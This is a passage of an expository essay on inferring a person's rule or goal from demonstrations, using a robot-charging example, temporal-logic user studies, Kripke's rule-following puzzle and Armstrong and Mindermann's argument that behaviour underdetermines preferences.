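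Average accuracy across all groups was 65%. If people are equally accurate about right and wrong rules, an approval multiplies the odds that a rule is right by 65/35, or about 1.9. By comparison, one left run after the table moved multiplied the odds against the easiest route by 10. A teacher may be better at recognising her own rule than participants were at judging someone else's, but these studies don't test that.

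Training in the notation helps, but a trained person's approval of a rule is still not reliable. *Little Tricky Logic*, by Ben Greenman and colleagues, reports four rounds of surveys. The first surveyed 90 students to find revealing questions, and the other three tested 57 students, 29 researchers and 11 more students.

| Group | Errors when translating formulas into English | Errors when translating English into formulas |
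|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students | 24% | 47% |

Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought that "x until y" could be true even if y never happened. The same mistake spoils the first attempt at a formula for not charging while wet. The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out an "always", which can turn a rule for the whole run into a rule for its first step.

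People did better with single traces. Greenman and colleagues found evidence of a misconception in only 82 of 728 answers (11%) about whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find edge cases that obey a rule but may violate the person's intention, and show them to whoever is checking the rule.

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. Their tool, PICK, starts with several candidate formulas and asks the user about examples that distinguish them, as Roy and Huang's learner does. But it drops a candidate only after two answers against it, so one slip doesn't eliminate the right formula. Fifty people, recruited online without any requirement to know temporal logic, used PICK on three problems and found the right formula 56% of the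 time. Trained people in two earlier studies had succeeded 43% and 44% of the time on the same problems. The comparison is biased in PICK's favour, because the trained people had to write their formulas, while PICK's candidates always included the right one. The difference in success rates was statistically clear on only one of the three problems.

A test of the rule should also be able to show that every candidate is wrong. In another of Prasad and colleagues' experiments, people had to choose a pattern that matched valid calendar dates, but none of the candidates was right. Only 26% of those who chose from a list noticed this. With PICK, 70% rejected all the candidates if they could see the list, and 66% if they couldn't. PICK users may just reject everything more readily, though. In a separate experiment on access rules, where a right answer was available, they were two to four times as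 likely as the comparison group to end up with no candidate.

### Learning how people pack a box

Cuellar and colleagues compared rules learned from people's demonstrations with rules those people wrote down. Their 35 participants packed red, green and blue rectangles into a box on a screen. Each participant first saw eight finished arrangements, which the researchers had designed to satisfy 12 formulas. The participant then made eight arrangements that followed whatever patterns they had noticed, described the patterns in English, and wrote them in a simple logic that describes positions and contact.

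Like an invariant miner, the learning algorithm kept the formulas that held in all eight of a participant's arrangements and passed a chance test, here with a 5% cut-off. For 20 participants, the test used random placements. For the other 15, it used arrangements that people in the first group had made before seeing any patterns, a direct measure of what indifferent people do. Participants' ratings of the results didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

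The table gives the percentage of participants whose rule included each kind of requirement.

| Requirement | Learned from demonstrations | Written in logic | Written in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours in the right relative positions | 100% | 80–86% | 94% |
| Each object touches another of its colour | 100% | 20% | 83% |
| Objects fit snugly into corners | 88–91% | 6–9% | 63% |
| Objects stay inside the box | 74–88% | 0–3% | 3% |

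On average, the learned rules included 92% of the 12 formulas, the English descriptions 61% and the written formulas 28%. Hardly anyone mentioned that the objects should be inside the box, presumably because it seemed too obvious. People asked to state a rule can therefore leave out requirements that their behaviour reveals.

The researchers also generated one new arrangement from each participant's learned rule and one from the written formula. Participants generally agreed that the first matched the patterns in their own arrangements and disagreed that the second did. Having them judge arrangements avoids the problem of reading formulas.

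But this test is much better at catching missing requirements than unwanted ones. If the algorithm had mistaken a habit for a requirement, the new arrangement would have followed the habit and still looked right. The percentages also miss unwanted requirements, because they measure how many of the 12 formulas a rule included, not how many others it added. The 12 formulas are also the researchers' rule for the original examples, and a participant may have had a different rule in mind. To test a doubtful requirement, the observer should show the person an arrangement that breaks only that requirement, just as he showed the teacher a run to the right of the table.

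### What to report with a recovered rule

The same 12 runs gave odds of 4,096 to 1 or 3.5 to 1, depending on what the observer assumed. A reader can't judge a recovered rule without knowing such assumptions, so a report of one should state four things:

- The candidate class, including the facts that the log recorded, any limit on the size of the rules, and how many candidates the observer checked.
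- The demonstrator model, including how an indifferent person would behave, where that estimate comes from, and whether the runs were independent.
- The settings observed, including what the observer changed between runs and what stayed the same. If he also tested the rule, he should describe how he chose the tests, since random ones can miss the errors that matter most.
- The surviving rivals, with the observation that would separate each one from the reported rule.

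For the table, suppose the teacher passes left three more times after the move and rejects a run to the right, but nobody has checked the floor. The report could read as follows:

"We considered three rules before watching: keep left of the table, keep right, and no restriction. The log recorded only the positions of the robot and the table. We assumed the runs were independent, and estimated from people without a rule that an indifferent person would pass left 90% of the time before we moved the table and 10% afterwards. All 15 runs took place in one room with one control stick. They favour 'keep left' over taking the easiest route by about 3,500 to 1, and the teacher rejected a run to the right. She may instead be avoiding something on the right that we didn't record. We could test this by clearing that side of the floor and asking her to judge the same run again."

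## Whether conduct can settle which rule a person follows

The observer in the room with the table reported every rival rule he could think of, but infinitely many others fit the same 15 runs, such as "keep left until the end of next year, then keep right". Philosophers have asked since the 1950s whether any amount of conduct could rule out all such rivals. Some have gone further and asked whether there is any fact about which rule a person follows.

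### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman posed the problem for predictions in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before some future moment t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and, since t is still to come, also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two predict different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

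Saul Kripke applied a similar puzzle to a person's intentions in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which discusses Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic replies that you have always used "+" for a function called quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

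If the sceptic is right, the answer that fits your past intention is 5. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, she grants you a perfect memory and full access to your own mind and past behaviour. She then asks which fact about them makes it true that you meant plus. Your past sums fit both functions. You could say that you were following a general instruction, such as "count the two heaps together", but she can then ask what you meant by "count". Kripke agrees that her suggestion is wild, but argues that if it is false, some fact must make it false.

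The same construction works for the tile floor. The teacher's rule is never to charge while wet. The switching rule is the same for the first 1,000 steps of a run, but after that it forbids charging while dry instead. If no run so far has lasted more than 1,000 steps, every run so far that satisfies one rule also satisfies the other.

The observer can ask the teacher to judge a run in which a wet robot charges at step 1,001. If she rejects it, this switching rule is wrong, but the sceptic can move the switch to step one million, or to any point beyond the longest run that anyone has judged. A complete set of labelled traces would eventually eliminate each of these rules, but nobody ever has one. Similarly, the researchers who tested security software noted that they would miss a backdoor that opens only after 100 repeated messages.

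### What the teacher would do

A natural reply is that the teacher's rule covers runs she has never seen because of how she would judge them. She may be disposed to accept every run that obeys her rule and reject every other run, just as sugar is soluble even if nobody puts it in water.

Kripke objects that dispositions are finite. Some runs are so long that the teacher would die before the recording ended, so she isn't disposed to give any verdict on them. Her dispositions therefore fit the ordinary rule no better than they fit a switching rule that differs from it only on those runs.

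He also objects that dispositions include mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who systematically forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions determined what she meant, 28 would be the right answer, because she would be correctly calculating a function other than addition. Similarly, a teacher who always loses track of wetness after a second puddle would have a rule with an exception for second puddles, when we want to be able to say that she misjudged those runs.

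Kripke's third objection is that a disposition concerns what a person will do, while a rule concerns what she should do. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, finds this objection unconvincing because, even if the concept of meaning is normative, the fact that makes a claim about meaning true could still be a disposition.

Simon Blackburn answered the first objection that ordinary objects also have infinitely many dispositions. A glass would break if struck at any of infinitely many places and angles, and it would break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian accepts this for the glass, since we can imagine it breaking elsewhere without changing the glass. But to imagine the teacher judging a run of 10¹⁰⁰ steps, we have to give her a different brain. He compares crediting her with that disposition to saying that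 a tortoise can overtake a hare because it would if it were much bigger and faster.

The comparison also counts against appealing to idealised dispositions, the verdicts she would give with unlimited memory and an unlimited lifespan. Kripke objected that nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would do, and that she might go insane. This shows only that we can't assert the theory yet. The tortoise objection is better because it applies even if we know exactly what the enlarged brain would do.

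Idealisation seems more promising for everyday mistakes, because an observer can ask the teacher again when she is rested and the room is quiet. But some people forget to carry even then. If ideal conditions are defined as those in which she applies her rule correctly, the observer must already know her rule to identify them. In 2020 Jared Warren proposed a weaker condition, that she nearly always gives the right answer when clear-headed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed person could still mean some odd function and apply it incorrectly. A description of her alertness can't rule this out unless it also includes what she means.

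C. B. Martin and John Heil suggest that the teacher already has a procedure ready for runs of any length, and that only her memory and lifespan limit its use. This is attractive because the automaton for her rule has just three states, and nothing in it depends on the length of the run. The smallest automaton for the switching rule has 2,002 states, because it has to count to 1,000 while tracking whether the robot is wet. If we could find a three-state mechanism in her head, it would be good evidence against the switching rule.

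Boghossian answers with an example from Edward Stabler. A wire carries electrical pulses, so we might describe it as computing the function that returns whatever number it receives. After 57 pulses it burns out. It may have computed that function and then broken, or it may have correctly computed another function that changes at 58. Which of these happened depends on what counts as normal operation for the wire. The designer's intentions settle this for a manufactured device, but nobody designed the teacher's brain. Natural selection is unlikely to have fixed it either, at least for numbers that no human could ever reach.

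The wire objection is good when the rule switches exactly where the mechanism fails, but much weaker when it switches at step 1,000, which a healthy teacher could reach. To reverse her verdicts there, she would need some way of keeping count, and we could look for it. Evidence about the mechanism could therefore exclude many of the switching rules that matter in practice, even if it can't exclude them all.

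### Default rules and shared practice

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, agrees that fit with behaviour can't settle what a person intends. We might explain her choices by giving each possible world a probability, for what she believes, and a value, for what she wants. If we group together the worlds in which she has the same evidence and behaves in the same way, her predicted choices depend only on each group's total probability and average value. As long as we keep these fixed, we can rearrange the probabilities and values within a group to attribute to her a longing for horrible things to happen out of sight, without changing any prediction.

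Lewis's solution is that some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that share them really resemble one another. Green is more natural than grue, and adding is more natural than "quadding", which he calls "worse by a disjunction". For Lewis, part of what it is to intend something is that the best interpretation assigns that intention, and the best interpretation favours natural properties. It therefore assigns the intention to add by default. A person can intend to quadd, but only if she says or thinks something that fits quadding better.

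The observer can therefore assume that the ban on charging while wet has no time limit unless something suggests one. If the teacher says that the ban ends when the waterproof sockets arrive in June, the observer has the positive evidence he needs to infer a rule with a switch.

Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that people usually know what they mean without inferring it from facts about naturalness. This second objection is a problem for an account of how the teacher knows her own mind, but it matters less to an observer, who has to infer her rule anyway.

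The sceptical solution, which Kripke proposes on Wittgenstein's behalf, accepts that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic wants, but explains why we still attribute rules to people. We say that a grocer means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough, and this is useful when we want to buy five apples. The teacher's verdicts match those of other supervisors, so they could say on the same basis that she follows the rule about charging.

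This is a plausible account of when people attribute rules, but it does not easily answer the sceptic. The claim that the grocer means addition is also a sentence with conditions for correct use, and the sceptic can ask what fixes those conditions. Adding more people doesn't help much either, because all the supervisors together have still judged only finitely many runs. Wright (1984) holds that, where objective meaning is concerned, a community is ultimately in no better position than a single speaker.

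### One behaviour, many goals

So far the rules have been strange, but the teacher has pursued them sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that ordinary behaviour can also come from a strange way of pursuing a goal. They describe a person with two components:

- a reward R, which represents what she wants
- a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy, meaning a choice of action for every situation

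The planner p includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. The observer knows her policy π perfectly and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that every reward belongs to some planner-reward pair that produces the policy π. The proof pairs any given reward with a planner that returns π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal, even when a teacher always moves a wet robot across a dryer before charging it.

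| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To charge the robot dry | Takes the best route to her goal |
| To prevent a dry charge | Takes the worst route to her goal |
| Nothing | Makes these moves whatever she wants |
| To make exactly these moves | Takes the move with the highest immediate reward |

More floors wouldn't help, because the policy already includes what she would do on each of them. A robot that acts on a wrong guess could also do real harm. A related theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues shows that, whatever the robot does, there is some reward consistent with her behaviour under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

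The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

1. A short program can compute π from any pair that fits, by applying the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than π.
2. Short programs can also build the last two pairs in the table from π. For the last one, give each move that π makes a reward of 1 and every other move a reward of 0, then add a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
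3. Those pairs are therefore within a small constant, c, of the simplest pair possible.
4. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds at most c to the complexity. This makes the second pair about as simple as the first.

They also argue that the true pair is more complex than the last two, because it has to specify which of her choices are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of such a person would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, which they support with examples such as the disagreement between cultures about what is rational.

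Two pairs that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in prior probability. If each extra bit halves that probability and c is ten bits, one pair could start out about 1,000 times as probable as its reverse. The more probable pair might be the wrong one, and no behaviour would change those odds.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what another person wants and what mistakes that person makes. They conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about likely goals and reasonable planning that can't be learned from observation alone. The demonstrator models for the tile world include such assumptions, for example that a person satisfies her own rule at least as often as random movement would.

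Requiring the teacher to do better than chance removes the second and third pairs in the table. The last pair remains, because she is far better than chance at making exactly the moves she makes. The observer can remove it by assuming that she cares more about where the robot ends up than about each move for its own sake. Few people would dispute either assumption about a person steering a robot, but it is much harder to agree on which of her detours are mistakes.

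Asking the teacher questions still requires assumptions, because her answers are also behaviour. A teacher who always did the opposite of what served her goals would answer questions that way too. Her answers become evidence about her rule once we assume that she is trying to answer truthfully.

Evidence about how she reaches a decision can do more to distinguish the four planners, because they could produce the same moves through different processes. For example, she might hesitate when a new floor offers two equally good routes, which we would expect if she compares routes but not if she repeats fixed moves. The observer still has to assume how hesitation relates to planning, but he may be able to test that assumption on people whose goals he knows.

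### Simple in which language?

A preference for simple rules depends on the language the observer writes them in. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a language could use the single symbol "0" for the true planner and reward, and very long descriptions for everything else. The complexities that two languages assign to the same rule differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

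Even a small change of vocabulary can reverse the order of two rules by size. Suppose the log records whether the robot is at a charger, whether it is wet, and whether the step is "early" (among the first 1,000). The robot is "wry" if it is wet at an early step or dry at a later one. The symbol ↔ means that two conditions both hold or both fail, and size is again the number of distinct subformulas.

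| Rule | Written with "wet" | Size | Written with "wry" | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never charge while wet | G ¬(charger ∧ wet) | 5 | G ¬(charger ∧ (wry ↔ early)) | 7 |
| Switching rule | G ¬(charger ∧ (wet ↔ early)) | 7 | G ¬(charger ∧ wry) | 5 |

Given the same runs, a learner that prefers small formulas would choose the teacher's rule in the first vocabulary and the switching rule in the second.

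The mention of step 1,000 in the definition of "wry" is not a reason to reject it, because someone who grew up with "wry" would need step 1,000 to define "wet", as wry at early steps and not wry later. Goodman gave this answer to the same complaint about "grue". Counting states has the same problem. The switching rule needs 2,002 states only because the automaton has to count the steps itself. If the log recorded whether each step was early, three states would be enough for either rule.

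Goodman's solution was to prefer "entrenched" words, meaning those that people have long used in successful predictions. Such words are a better guide to someone's intentions than to the colour of emeralds, because she presumably thinks in words that she uses, while the colour of emeralds doesn't depend on how we talk. The observer should therefore take his propositions from the way the teacher describes the task, and report where he got them.

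### The same traces for different reasons

Suppose every red tile on the floor is hot and every other tile is cool. One teacher avoids red tiles because heat damages the robot. Another avoids them because her employer uses red to mark areas that are off limits. The log records colour but not temperature, so both teachers accept the same traces. Even a learner that recovered the whole set of accepted traces would return "never touch red" for both.

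| Tile | Teacher who avoids heat | Teacher who avoids red |
|---|---|---|
| Hot and red | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Cool and red | Crosses it | Avoids it |
| Hot and grey | Avoids it | Crosses it |

Neither reason is strange, so a preference for natural properties doesn't help the observer choose between them. He can tell them apart by laying down a cool red tile and telling the teachers that it is cool. Otherwise the first teacher, who avoids heat, will avoid it too. If nobody thinks of this test, a robot that learned "never touch red" will drive onto hot grey tiles.

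Once the log includes temperature, the two teachers have different formal rules. But however many facts the log includes, people's reasons can still differ in a way that depends on a fact it leaves out. An example is the two teachers who would disagree only after someone fitted a waterproof socket.

### Claims that survive the sceptic

The observer can still establish something useful if he states which rules he considered and which situations he means. Suppose he considers only automata with at most ten states that read water, dryers, chargers and lava. Two automata with m and n states that accept different traces must disagree about some trace of at most

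m + n − 2

steps. With ten states each, the limit is 18 steps. If the teacher's verdicts on all traces of up to 18 steps are correct, at most one rule in the class fits them, and that rule also covers runs of every greater length. She needn't judge all those traces one by one, since L* can find the rule from a much smaller selection.

The switching rule is outside this class because it needs 2,002 states. The observer has excluded it only by assumption, since none of the person's verdicts on short runs counts against it. If he isn't willing to assume so much, he can limit the situations instead and claim only that she forbids charging while wet in runs of up to 1,000 steps. That claim is true whether she follows the ordinary rule or the switching rule, and it is enough for a robot that starts a new run at least every 1,000 steps.

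He can limit the claim about red tiles to floors where red tiles are hot and other tiles are cool. For both claims, he should add that he assumed the teacher was trying to follow her rule and answering truthfully. If someone later plans a run of 5,000 steps or lays a cool red tile, the claims no longer apply, and he should ask her about the new case.
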